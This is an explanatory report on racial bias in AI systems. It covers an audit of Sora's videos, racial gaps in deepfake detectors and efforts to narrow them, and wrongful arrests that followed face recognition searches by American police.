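Suppose, with invented numbers, that videos of European Americans have an average score of 0.030, videos of African Americans have an average of 0.010, and the standard deviation is 0.018. Then *d* = (0.030 − 0.010)/0.018, or about 1.1. Both averages are positive, so both groups are closer to the pleasant videos than to the unpleasant ones. The effect size measures only how much closer one group is than the other, relative to the variation between videos.

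Researchers usually call a *d* above 0.8 large. In this test, *d* cannot go much above 2, because the standard deviation covers both groups and grows with the gap between them. If the scores in each group form bell curves of similar width, a *d* of 1.1 means a random video from the first group would score higher than a random video from the second about 83% of the time.

### Race and pleasantness

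Sun and colleagues measured a *d* of 1.13 for European Americans compared with African Americans. To check whether chance could explain the gap, they divided the same videos into two groups in other ways. Fewer than one in 1,000 of these divisions produced a gap as large.

| More associated with pleasantness | Less associated with pleasantness | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | Insects | 1.54 |
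| Musical instruments | Weapons | 1.18 |
| European American names | African American names | 1.04 |
| European Americans | African Americans | 1.13 |
| European American men | African American men | 1.41 |
| African American women | European American women | 0.24 (not significant) |

The gap between the racial groups was almost as large as the gap between musical instruments and weapons. It came mainly from the videos of men. The difference for women was small, ran in the opposite direction, and could be due to chance. The prompts mentioned race or a name associated with it, but not how pleasant the person should look.

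### Jobs, awards and the debiasing prompt

Sun and colleagues used prompts that did not mention race for 17 occupations and seven academic awards, then measured whether each set of videos was closer to their videos of European Americans or of African Americans. Videos of the five occupations they classed as White-associated, such as lawyer and scientist, leaned towards European Americans by an average *d* of 0.93. Videos of the five they classed as Black-associated, such as janitor and bus driver, leaned the same way, but by an average of only 0.27.

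Across the occupations, the effect sizes had a correlation of 0.83 with the share of White workers in the United States. The effect sizes therefore tended to rise with that share, but this doesn't show that Sora's videos matched the workforce, because a model could exaggerate every difference and still have a high correlation. Human viewers did find exaggeration by gender. They saw men in more than 27 of the 30 videos of doctors, while about 63% of American doctors are men.

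Across the seven awards, the correlation between the race effect sizes and the share of winners who were not Black was 0.99. Four of the awards have never had a Black winner, and the economics prize has had one, so the result depends heavily on the literature and peace prizes. The correlation supports the claim that Sora's videos follow historical patterns, but seven data points with so little variation can't establish a precise relationship.

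*d* also has no obvious correct value. Zero would mean that videos of janitors were equally close to both racial sets, but in 2024 about 60% of American janitors were White and 18% Black. A small lean towards European Americans may therefore match the workforce better than zero would. A film-maker depicting a typical workplace and a school that wants pupils to see themselves in every job could reasonably want different results.

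Sun and colleagues then added a sentence to the occupation and award prompts: "Please ensure that your output is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." Other researchers had developed the wording for language models, on the theory that large models can correct themselves when asked. With Sora, the added sentence shifted results towards Black people and women, whether or not they had been underrepresented. This reduced the lean towards White people in occupations such as lawyer, but it also strengthened the association with Black people in videos of janitors and postal workers, which were already Black-associated occupations.

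Before the change, all five Black-associated occupations leaned slightly towards European Americans. The added sentence made several of them lean towards African Americans instead. The study's summary describes this as making an existing bias worse, but the earlier measurements had shown no lean towards African Americans in these occupations. The practical problem is much the same, since a company that added the sentence to every request could produce more videos of Black janitors while believing it had removed a stereotype. To avoid this, it would have to measure each occupation separately and decide what result it wanted.

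Small changes in wording also affected the measurements. When Sun and colleagues used prompts with the word "working", the videos became more associated with men. Their exact effect sizes therefore apply to the prompts they used, even if the general pattern holds more widely.

### Whether the bias comes from CLIP

CLIP was also trained on material made by people, and earlier researchers have found social biases in similar models. If CLIP places Black faces closer to "murder" and "filth" than it places White faces, its scores will show a gap even when Sora gives everyone the same expression and lighting. The *d* of 1.13 could then result from bias in CLIP.

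In one check of VEAT, Sun and colleagues generated videos for ten categories, such as lakes, rainbows, war and tumours, from a picture collection that people had rated for pleasantness. VEAT's results correlated with those ratings at 0.91. This shows that CLIP can separate pleasant scenes from unpleasant ones roughly as people do, but the categories included no human faces, where a racial bias in CLIP would matter.

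They also asked human raters to count how many people in the occupation and award videos appeared to be European American or male. The counts showed associations in the same direction as CLIP's measurements. They then generated 30 videos from more natural prompts, such as a lawyer eating lunch or a postal worker carrying a box to a door, and three people judged each video. For the categories that VEAT had associated with European Americans, more than 90% of the videos matched the earlier result, though each category had only five clips.

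These counts largely resolve the objection for occupations, because the reviewers also saw mostly White lawyers in the videos. They do not resolve it for pleasantness, because the reviewers recorded the apparent race and gender of the people on screen, not whether Black men looked angrier, sadder or more threatening than White men.

The results for women are some evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that CLIP places all darker skin closer to unpleasant things. If it did, Black women should also have scored lower than White women, and they did not. But CLIP could still have a bias specific to Black men, as many people do.

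Measurements made with CLIP can also miss a bias. Nearly all the videos of doctors showed men, yet CLIP gave a gender effect size of −0.04, or practically none. Sun and colleagues attribute this to clothing and other features of the job that did not appear in the plain videos of men and women. When they compared the doctors with videos of male and female doctors instead, the effect size rose above 0.8.

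A better test of the pleasantness result would first run CLIP on photographs of real Black and White people with similar expressions, poses and lighting. If *d* for those photographs were near zero, most of the 1.13 would have to come from Sora, but if it were 1, the result would show little about Sora. Researchers could also ask people to rate the expressions in the videos, though they would need a varied group of raters, since people have racial biases too.

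### Sora's closure and the prospects for repeating the audit

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing Sora. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April as the last day of the app and website, and 24 September as the closing date for the API, which let other companies' software use the model.

OpenAI said it needed to concentrate its staff and computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. Citing The Wall Street Journal, The Decoder reports that Sora cost about $1 million a day, that its users had fallen from about a million to 500,000, and that staff worried about copyright and about low-quality clips damaging the brand. Tangermann, also drawing on the Journal, argues in *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning* that the shortage of computing power mattered more than Sora's cost or the legal risk. MacRumors'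 *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) adds that interest in the app had faded partly because OpenAI restricted videos of celebrities.

These explanations are compatible, since OpenAI might have found the computing power for a more popular product. The strongest evidence is for the shortage, because OpenAI reportedly moved Sora's capacity to a new model for coding and business products before it announced the closure. If MacRumors is right, restrictions like the one on King contributed indirectly, although many apps lose users once the novelty wears off. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) mentions the public alarm about deepfakes but does not report that this alarm caused the decision. None of these accounts attributes the closure to racist videos or the VEAT audit.

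The closure did not remove clips that users had already copied to other platforms, but it made the audit much harder to repeat. VPNCentral's *OpenAI scales back Sora as it retires older video tools* reports that OpenAI had withdrawn the original Sora in the United States before the app closed. The API would have let researchers generate thousands of videos automatically, but it served Sora 2, so they could not have used it to reproduce a study of the earlier model.

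Sun and colleagues published a link to their code and data, including 3,660 videos. Other researchers can reanalyze the videos with a different model in place of CLIP or collect human ratings of the faces, and either would help settle the dispute over pleasantness. But they can't try new prompts, generate larger samples or find out whether OpenAI later reduced the associations.

Sora may return in another form, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* (October 2026). *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026) summarised the details. OpenAI was negotiating with a film-technology start-up whose founders include the producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, Sora's former head of research. It was unclear whether the start-up would receive the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. The start-up planned to adapt the product for professional film-makers,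 so even if it received the weights, a new audit might give different results without showing that the first was wrong.

Researchers can apply the same method to Google's and ByteDance's current generators, but those companies can also change or withdraw a model at any time. A generator with downloadable weights would be better for a repeatable audit, because researchers could keep the exact version they tested and let others run it again.

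## Deepfake detectors that err more often for some racial groups

Watermarks and signed metadata work only if the generator adds them and nobody removes them. To check other videos, a platform or newsroom can use a deepfake detector, a model trained to tell synthetic or altered recordings from genuine ones. Several detectors wrongly flag genuine faces from some racial groups about three times as often as those from others. Researchers have narrowed these gaps in the laboratory, but mostly on still images and older kinds of fakes.

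### From a face to a verdict

Most of the detectors that researchers have checked for racial gaps examine one frame at a time. The software crops the face and passes it to a neural network, which gives it a score between 0 and 1. For a video, the software can average the frame scores. It labels anything above a threshold set by the operator as fake. A clip with frame scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 averages 0.6, so it counts as fake at a threshold of 0.5 and as genuine at 0.7. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine clips.

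The network learns from its training examples which signs indicate a fake. It may learn to detect the seam around a swapped face, or unusually smooth skin. But skin texture also varies with age, make-up, lighting and camera. If a texture happens to be more common in the training fakes than in the genuine examples, the network will rate real people who have it as more likely to be fake.

Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection*, looked for this false cue with heat maps of the image areas that most affected a detector's score. In genuine pictures, two existing detectors responded to broad areas of facial skin instead of specific features such as the mouth. This fits the texture explanation but doesn't prove it, because a heat map shows which area a network responds to but not which property of that area. The pattern was similar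 in every group, so it cannot by itself explain why detectors err more often for some groups.

Colour and lighting may matter too. *FairReL* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated a detector's internal patterns into coarse and fine ones. Racial and gender groups differed most in the coarse patterns, which carry skin tone and lighting, while fakes differed from genuine pictures most in the fine ones.

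Researchers usually report accuracy as AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random genuine recording. Guessing gives 50%. Detectors often exceed 95% on fakes made with the same tools as their training examples, but do much worse on unfamiliar fakes. In *BabelFake*'s tests, the best of 11 detector versions had an AUC of 79.8%. Its AUC was only 43.8%, worse than guessing, on fakes in which one program had redrawn the lips but kept the genuine soundtrack.

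### Who is hurt by each error

Suppose a platform checks one genuine clip from each of 10,000 people in group A and 10,000 people in group B. If the detector's false positive rate is 4% for group A and 12% for group B, it wrongly labels clips from 400 people in group A and 1,200 people in group B as fake.

A false positive hurts the person whose genuine recording a detector flags as fake. A witness may lose the only evidence of an assault, or a bank may reject a customer's identity check. The error also helps anyone the recording incriminates, who can cite the detector to claim the footage is fake. A false negative hurts the person shown in the fake and anyone it deceives. Brown and Russell (2026) warn in *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* that forgers could target groups whose fakes a detector tends to miss.

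### The 2021 audit

*An Examination of Fairness of AI Models for Deepfake Detection* (Trinh and Liu, 2021) provided some of the earliest evidence of racial gaps. Trinh and Liu trained three detectors on FaceForensics++, a standard collection of 1,000 genuine and 4,000 manipulated videos. They then tested the detectors on face photographs balanced by race and gender, and on fakes they had made by blending two faces from the same group.

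The most accurate detector was a network called Xception that was also trained on "blended images", simple fakes that a program makes by merging two photographs. The table gives its error rates for the racial categories used in the study.

| Group | Genuine pictures flagged | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Caucasian men | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| Caucasian women | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| African men | 9.4% | 15.4% |
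| African women | 13.3% | 9.9% |
| Asian men | 10.5% | 8.2% |
| Asian women | 22.4% | 7.3% |
| Indian men | 7.4% | 7.7% |
| Indian women | 13.5% | 7.0% |

The detector flagged genuine pictures of Asian women 3.3 times as often as those of Caucasian men. It missed fakes of African men most often. A single accuracy figure for each race would have hidden much of this, since Asian men had a slightly lower false positive rate than Caucasian women.

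The blended images improved the detector for every group but widened the relative gap between groups. Without them, Xception flagged 31.7% of genuine pictures as fake, and African women had the highest rate, 40.3%. With them, the overall rate fell to 11.4%. The rate fell least for Asian women, from 28.7% to 22.4%. The ratio of the highest group rate to the lowest rose from 1.5 to 3.3.

Trinh and Liu traced the likely cause to the training data. About 62% of the genuine videos in FaceForensics++ showed Caucasian people, and fewer than 5% showed people from the African or Indian group. In 59% of the fake videos, the swapped faces belonged to people of different races or genders. Among the blended images with an Asian woman's face in the foreground, 35% placed it on a Caucasian woman and only 21% on another Asian woman. A network trained on such examples could easily learn to associate Asian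 women's features with fakery. But Trinh and Liu did not retrain a detector on same-race swaps, so they could not confirm that this caused the gap.

### Larger tests by skin tone

Lin, Santosh and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Face*, assembled about 400,000 genuine face pictures and 1.2 million fake ones made with 37 generation methods. The collection includes frames from deepfake videos and faces from image generators such as Midjourney. A program labelled skin tone by finding the main skin colour in each picture and matching it to one of ten shades. Automatic labelling made it practical to cover so many pictures, but skin tone is not the same as race, and the colour in a photograph depends partly on lighting.

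Ezeakunne and colleagues list results on this collection for ten existing detectors. They define a gap as the largest difference between any two groups in either the false positive rate or the share of fakes caught. The gaps were 3.2 to 6.3 percentage points by gender and 6.5 to 19.9 by skin tone. When they grouped people by both gender and skin tone, the gaps were 9.6 to 21.4 points, so testing each characteristic separately understates the disparity.

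All ten detectors had an AUC of at least 97.8%, yet they flagged between 11% and 20% of genuine pictures as fake. This is possible because AUC measures how well a detector ranks pictures across all thresholds, while the share of genuine pictures flagged depends on the threshold used. The training data probably contributed, since training on three fakes for every genuine picture can bias a network towards "fake" in uncertain cases.

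Dark-skinned men and women had the highest false positive rates. Scarcity alone can't explain this, because the three lightest skin shades make up less than 1% of the collection. Lu and colleagues found that an ordinary Xception detector flagged genuine faces of Black women as fake more than three times as often as those of white men. The 2021 audit found a gap of similar size, but for a different group.

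### Balancing the data

The simplest fix is to represent groups more equally in the training data. Training on *GBDF* (2022), a gender-balanced collection of deepfakes, reduced gender gaps "to some extent", but the tests did not cover race.

Szandala, Ezzeddine and colleagues (2025), in *Fair-FLIP*, balanced a collection of 190,335 pictures by discarding some from the larger ethnic groups. False positive rates became more equal across groups, as the lowest rate went from 52% to 67% of the highest, but accuracy fell from 87.3% to 76.5%.

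Keeping every picture and showing the network those from small groups more often harms overall detection less. In a small-scale test by Ezeakunne and colleagues, this reduced the combined gap by gender and skin tone from 17.2 to 14.3 points, while AUC fell only from 98.2% to 98.0%. The gap was still large, perhaps because repeating the same few faces does not teach a network how much other faces in that group vary.

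### Training on the worst errors

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on each example. Ju, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fairness in Deepfake Detection*, replaced that average with one that concentrates on the worst results. The version that needs no group labels minimises this quantity:

worst-share loss = the smallest value, over all λ, of λ + (1/α) × average of max(loss − λ, 0)

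This equals the average loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest loss. Suppose 90 pictures have a loss of 0.1 and ten have a loss of 1.0. The ordinary average is 0.19. With α set to 10%, λ = 0.1 gives 0.1 + 10 × 0.09 = 1.0, which is the average loss of the ten worst pictures, so training concentrates on them.

No group that makes up at least a share α of the data can have an average loss above this value, even if nobody knows who belongs to it. Smaller groups have no such guarantee. Light-skinned men make up only about 0.35% of the AI-Face training pictures, so protecting them would require an α so small that a few blurred or mislabelled pictures could dominate training. Ju and colleagues' other version uses group labels and gives more weight to the groups with the highest losses.

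Both versions narrowed the gap between racial groups on the dataset they were trained on, but did so less reliably on others. Ding, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Bias, Aligning Distributions*, measured the gap by adding up how far each racial group's false positive rate was from the overall rate. On FaceForensics++, which all the detectors were trained on, either version cut the total from 19.8 points to about 5.5. On DFDC, a collection built for the Deepfake Detection Challenge, the total was 19.4 points with ordinary training, 9.3 with the version without labels and 22.4 with the version with labels. On AI-Face, both versions had a larger total than an ordinary Xception detector.

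### A separate threshold for each group

An operator can also change the thresholds without changing the network. Suppose that, at a threshold of 0.5, a detector flags 12% of group B's genuine clips and misses 10% of the fakes that depict its members. Raising the threshold to 0.7 for group B might reduce false positives to 4% but increase missed fakes to 22%. Fewer members of group B would be wrongly discredited, but more fakes depicting them would go undetected.

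Brown and Russell tested separate thresholds for 14 groups, defined by gender and ethnicity, on OpenForensics, a collection of pictures of people in everyday scenes. They chose the thresholds that gave the worst-served group the highest accuracy on validation pictures. On new pictures, the worst group's accuracy with Xception fell from 92.9% to 87.0%, and 12 of the 14 groups did worse. The gap in false positive rates between groups grew from 5.3 to 18.7 percentage points. The smaller groups probably had too few validation pictures to produce reliable thresholds.

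Separate thresholds also require a racial label for every face the detector checks. A platform would have to ask its users for their race or let software guess it from their faces, as Brown and Russell did. A wrong guess would apply the wrong threshold, and some people don't fit any category. Brown and Russell point out that collecting such labels can raise legal or ethical problems.

One proposed fix adds a small second network that needs no racial labels. It receives the detector's score and a numerical summary of the face, then adjusts the score. On the same pictures, this raised the worst group's accuracy to 94.1%, and 13 of the 14 groups did at least as well as before. The gap in false positive rates still rose slightly, to 6.3 percentage points. The second network corrects the errors using proxies for race in the summary, so the method is not blind to race.

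### Features that work alike across groups

Two studies from 2026 tried to stop detectors from learning cues that work differently for different groups. Ezeakunne and colleagues first trained an Xception network for one pass through the data, with balanced sampling and penalties for differences between groups in average scores and in false positives. They then repeated two steps:

1. An algorithm sorts six groups, defined by gender and skin tone, into sets in a way that makes the detector's losses as unequal as possible.
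2. The network trains with a penalty if multiplying its output by some number other than 1 would reduce the loss in any of those sets.

The penalty is the squared slope of each set's loss at a multiplier of 1. It is zero when no set would have a lower loss with a different multiplier, which makes cues that help in only some sets less useful to the network. Ezeakunne and colleagues kept the balanced sampling and the two earlier penalties throughout training.

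Lu and colleagues started with CLIP, the image model also used in the Sora audit, and trained only a small part of it. In that part, they penalised average differences between racial and gender groups, separately for genuine and fake pictures. They also reduced group differences in the coarse and fine patterns described earlier. Both methods need group labels during training but not when someone uses the detector.

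For each repair method, the table compares a network that uses it with the same kind of network without it. The results for detectors trained on AI-Face come from Ezeakunne and colleagues, and those for detectors trained on FaceForensics++ come from Lu and colleagues.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUC before repair | AUC after | Gap before, in points | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Face | AI-Face | 98.6% | 99.4% | 10.5 | 1.5 |
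| AI-Face | Celeb-DF | 92.9% | 98.9% | 87.5 | 7.8 |
| AI-Face | DFD | 85.4% | 97.0% | 16.8 | 5.6 |
| AI-Face | DFDC | 75.2% | 95.6% | 61.4 | 14.7 |
| AI-Face | FaceForensics++ | 86.6% | 96.5% | 82.2 | 24.1 |
| FaceForensics++ | Celeb-DF | 78.5% | 80.6% | 13.4 | 7.0 |
| FaceForensics++ | DFD | 84.2% | 86.1% | 15.1 | 9.0 |
| FaceForensics++ | DFDC | 65.1% | 66.3% | 40.3 | 30.0 |

On AI-Face as a whole, the best of the ten earlier detectors had a gap of 9.6 points, so a gap of 1.5 is a large improvement. It was not achieved by making any group worse off, since the false positive rate was below 3.4% for all six. The researchers appear to have used test results to choose the final version of the network, because the fairness score they based the choice on matches the published test gaps. This probably inflates the result only slightly, as the next version had a similar score.

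The results for individual collections are less reliable. AI-Face includes pictures from all four of them, so the network had trained on similar material. Some groups also seem to have been very small. On Celeb-DF, five of the 11 detectors compared had gaps that were exact multiples of 12.5 percentage points, which would happen if one group had only eight pictures of one kind.

Lu and colleagues set a harder test by using three collections that their detector had not been trained on. It had a smaller gap than the eight other detectors they compared it with on all three. On DFDC, however, the gap was still 30 points, and the detector was not much better than guessing.

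Ding and colleagues removed the parts of a network that responded most differently to different groups, then aligned its scores across groups. On the DFDC dataset, this raised the Xception network's AUC from 56.1% to 61.9%, but reduced their measure of racial differences in false positives only from 19.4 to 17.9 points. With another network, ResNet-50, that measure rose from 17.5 to 18.7 points on the FaceForensics++ dataset.

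Repaired detectors can still contain information about group membership. Ezeakunne and colleagues' network had learned to use that information more evenly, but they could still tell from its internal features which of the six groups a face belonged to 41% of the time. Always guessing the largest group would have been right 17% of the time.

### When a smaller gap is not an improvement

In one experiment, Ezeakunne and colleagues penalised differences in false positives between groups but left out the penalty on group-specific cues. The network flagged every picture as fake, which left no gap between groups because the false positive rate was 100% for everyone. Training it on six times as many examples did not help.

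Brown and Russell trained a small network on several kinds of manipulation and tested it on an unseen kind that transfers one person's expressions to another's face. With ordinary training, the gaps between groups in false positive rates and in the share of fakes caught added up to 107 points. With Ju and colleagues' label-free loss, they added up to 22, but the AUC was 50.8%, close to chance. The gaps shrank largely because the detector could hardly distinguish fakes from genuine videos of anyone.

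Researchers can detect repairs that close the gap by making a group worse off if they compare each group's accuracy before and after the repair. Brown and Russell made this comparison and reported how many groups did at least as well as before. A repair that lowers group B's false positive rate from 12% to 5% and leaves group A's at 4% is clearly better than one that leaves group B's at 12% and raises group A's to match, although the second eliminates the gap. Choosing which error rate to equalise is a separate problem that arises for any score that sorts people into groups.

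### Newer fakes and full video

Most of these experiments used old fakes. FaceForensics++ dates from 2019, and AI-Face contains only still pictures, many from outdated image generators. The studies did not test their fixes on clips from Veo 3, Seedance 2.0 or similar generators. These clips have no seam around the face, so a detector would need other cues, and those cues could work better for different groups.

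*BabelFake* is closer to current conditions, with 379,582 fake clips, all with sound and most made with tools from 2025 or 2026. However, the clips show altered or animated people on webcams, not scenes generated from text. SpeechForensics, the most accurate detector overall, had the largest racial gap, with an AUC of 81.1% for white participants and 74.7% for everyone else. It learned how lips match speech from genuine recordings only, so swaps between races could not have caused its gap.

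For most of the other detectors, the difference was below four points, and those trained on the DeepSpeak collection had gaps of less than 1.6 points. But the test set contained only about 100 people. If it had the same ethnic mix as the whole collection, fewer than 30 of them were not white, so a few unusual recordings could have changed the result considerably. The comparison also combined Black, Asian and mixed-race participants and did not give false positive rates by group, so it can't show whose genuine videos a platform would wrongly reject.

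### Detectors in use

All the error rates above come from research models, and none of these studies tested a commercial detector. Trinh and Liu mention Microsoft's Video Authenticator, which was also trained on FaceForensics++, but give no results for it by group. The shared training data is a reason to check it for the same problem, though Microsoft could have corrected the problem with other data or a different threshold.

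These studies do not establish whether any deployed detector publishes its results by racial group. To compare a detector's accuracy across groups, a customer would need its false positive and false negative rates for each group at the threshold in use, the number of people tested, and when the fakes were made. An overall AUC of 99% would not be enough, because most detectors tested on AI-Face came close to that figure but wrongly flagged more than one in ten genuine pictures.

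## Face recognition and wrongful arrests

Police use face recognition to identify unknown people in pictures. The software compares a picture with a large collection of photographs and returns the ones that look most similar, even if the right person is not among them. American police have wrongly arrested at least 15 people after such searches, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has represented several of them. Most were Black, and tests have found that many algorithms confuse Black faces with one another more often than white faces. But some were white, and officers repeatedly skipped checks that would have cleared the person they arrested.

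### From a camera still to a suspect

A search starts with a probe image, often a frame from a security camera. The software finds the face and passes it to a neural network, which converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers like those CLIP produced for video frames in the Sora audit. Developers train the network so that two pictures of one person produce similar lists and pictures of different people dissimilar ones. When a group has few pictures in the training data, the embeddings of different people in that group tend to end up closer together.

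The software then compares the probe's embedding with those in a gallery of known people. Florida's system, called FACES, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, including mugshots and driver's licence photographs. At least 196 law enforcement agencies could search it, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for Robert Dillon, a Florida crab fisherman whom police wrongly arrested. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the photographs with the highest scores form a candidate list, which can contain dozens or hundreds of faces.

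Officers can easily misread the similarity score. It measures how close two embeddings are, on a scale that each vendor designs for itself, so Dillon's score of 93% did not mean a 93% chance that he was the man on camera. If the culprit's photograph is not in the gallery, every candidate is wrong, even one with a score of 93%.

Next, someone looks through the candidates and picks one. The ACLU's complaint cites an average error rate of about 30% for professional face examiners in simulated searches. Many police forces then show a witness the chosen photograph among several "fillers", pictures of people known to be innocent. An innocent candidate will usually look more like the culprit than any filler does, because the software chose the candidate for resembling the culprit, while officers chose the fillers for resembling the candidate. The witness's apparent confirmation is therefore not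 an independent check, since it comes from the same source as the original mistake, as on Arup's video call.

### Expected false matches

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the operator's threshold. The number of innocent people a search is expected to return is:

expected false matches = number of photographs in the gallery × false match rate

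If a face recognition system makes one false match per million comparisons, a search of ten million photographs returns ten innocent people on average. If the rate is ten times higher for one group, a search for a suspect from that group returns 100.

If the culprit is in the gallery and the software finds him, he is one of 11 candidates in the first search and one of 101 in the second. A candidate picked at random therefore has a 9% chance of being the culprit in the first search and a 1% chance in the second. In a gallery the size of Florida's, even the lower false match rate would produce 38 or 39 false matches per search.

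This calculation applies one rate to the whole gallery, but software mostly confuses people of the same sex, race and approximate age. The number of false matches therefore also depends on whose photographs are in the gallery. Suppose the software confuses a Black suspect with other Black people ten times per million comparisons, and almost never with anyone else. If two million of the ten million photographs show Black people, the search returns about 20 false matches. If the gallery instead consists of mugshots from a city that arrests Black residents more often, and five million of them show Black people, the same software returns about 50.

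An operator can raise the threshold to reduce false matches, with the same trade-off as in a deepfake detector. But some systems have no effective threshold and return a fixed number of the closest faces, so officers always receive candidates.

### Robert Williams in Detroit

In 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. A face recognition search of the Michigan State Police database, using a still of the thief, returned an expired licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man. Franklin Observer's *After a Bad Start in Boston in 2013* says Williams was nowhere near the shop that day. The still was grainy and badly lit, and the thief was not looking at the camera, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) in Williams's lawsuit.

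Police put the licence photograph in a line-up, and a security contractor picked it out. She had watched the footage but had not witnessed the theft, according to *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (Hill, 2020) in The New York Times. Officers arrested Williams in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. His was the first such arrest to become public.

James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, said that face recognition used by itself would misidentify someone about 96% of the time. He was not citing a measurement, but the figure is roughly what one would expect if a search returned 25 candidates and only one was correct, since 24 of the 25 (96%) would be wrong.

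Nobody can know whether Williams's race caused the false match. If the software falsely matched Black men ten times as often as white men, the higher rate would account for 90 of every 100 false matches of Black men, but nobody could tell which 90. The same kind of search for a white thief might also have returned an innocent white man.

Detroit settled the lawsuit in 2024. *AI Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, from the legal information site Humanoid Liability, puts the payment at $300,000. More importantly, the settlement bars Detroit officers from requesting an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo line-up, according to Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, an ACLU article from April 2026. The city also agreed to train its officers and to review earlier cases in which face recognition had led to a warrant.

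The rule would have stopped the warrant for Williams. It would probably also have protected Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff, two other Black residents whom Detroit police arrested after a false match and a line-up. Unlike the suspects in their cases, Oliver had arms covered in tattoos and Woodruff was eight months pregnant. In a brief supporting Woodruff's lawsuit, the ACLU (2024) argued that a witness identification based only on a search result is inherently suggestive.

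### Alain Vizcay Osorio and the Kentucky ruling

On 30 August 2024 a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a security-camera still through face recognition software, which returned an old booking photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of another man. Kilmer chose Osorio for reasons not given in the lawsuit, according to *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (Uniting Now, 2026), a newsletter that relies on press reports of the case.

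The suit reportedly alleges that Osorio and the suspect had little in common beyond being Black men with facial hair. Kilmer told the court he had used "investigatory tools" and did not mention face recognition. Osorio spent more than two weeks in jail in January 2025. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May, after he showed he had been at work in Nebraska.

In November 2026 US District Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's suit for false arrest and malicious prosecution. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also compared an unverified match to shaking a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy. At this stage, he rejected Kilmer's claim of qualified immunity, which protects officials from being sued unless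 they violated clearly established law.

The ruling does not establish that Kilmer broke the law, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. Other district courts do not have to follow the decision, but it still matters to police elsewhere because an officer who treats a match as an identification now risks personal liability.

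Meredith also found "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained the warrant if he had explained how he identified Osorio. In a similar case, Cleveland police concealed a face search when they applied for a warrant to search the home of a murder suspect named Tolbert, according to the ACLU of Ohio. The trial judge excluded the evidence they found there, and prosecutors appealed. The ACLU of Ohio objected to how police obtained the warrant, which is a separate question from whether the software identified the right man.

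### The known cases and the share who were Black

The ACLU's count reached 14 in April 2026 and 15 in June, when its *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) announced Dillon's lawsuit. The April list omits Osorio and Kylese Perryman, a Black man whom Minnesota police "carelessly and incorrectly identified" as another Black man, according to a lawsuit described by the ACLU of Minnesota. Adding these two gives at least 17. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives "at least nine" as of March 2026, so the total depends on which cases a compiler knows about and accepts.

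The true number of wrongful arrests is almost certainly higher than the number documented. A 2024 Washington Post investigation, listed in the AI Incident Database, found hundreds of arrests of people whom face recognition had connected to a crime. Many of them never learned of the search because police seldom disclose it. Most may have been guilty, but an innocent person can't complain about a search they don't know about.

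In April 2023, all five people known to have been wrongfully arrested because of face recognition were Black men, according to Marketplace's *How facial-recognition technology can lead to wrongful arrests* (2023). By August 2025, nine of the ten known were Black, as Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics* reported. Yu and Wessler say that most of the 14 people on their list were Black but give no figure. If the ACLU's current count of 15 includes all nine from August 2025, at least 60% of those 15 people are Black, compared with about 14% of the US population.

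That is a large disparity, but a list of 15 publicised cases can't show how much of it comes from the software. Police may run more searches for Black suspects, and Black people may be over-represented in the mugshot galleries. Lawyers and reporters may also have paid more attention to cases that fit a known pattern. The later fall in the share could partly reflect wider interest in other victims.

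Kimberlee Williams, a white grandmother from Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds committed in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had emailed the suspect's picture to a national list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a search and replied with her name. The investigator told one county's police that the identification came from face recognition. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her, so they had less reason to doubt the identification.

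Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, also spent nearly six months in jail over bank fraud in a distant state, in her case North Dakota. She is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). The lawsuit alleges that the search used the photograph on the suspect's fake identity card, although eSecurity Planet's *AI Facial Recognition Error Jails Tennessee Grandmother for Months* had reported that investigators searched with surveillance images. If the lawsuit is right, even a perfect search could have misled the police, because the person in the card's photograph was not necessarily the person using the card.

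Neither TechSpot's article about Lipps nor the ACLU's announcement about Dillon gives the person's race or blames the arrest on it, so these cases are not evidence of racial discrimination. Like the other cases, both involved poor police work. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child from a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. An employee had described the suspect as a regular customer, and a search of licence-plate readers had not found Dillon's vehicles in the area. The ACLU alleges that the officer left both facts out of his warrant application. The witness who picked Dillon from a line-up had not seen the crime.

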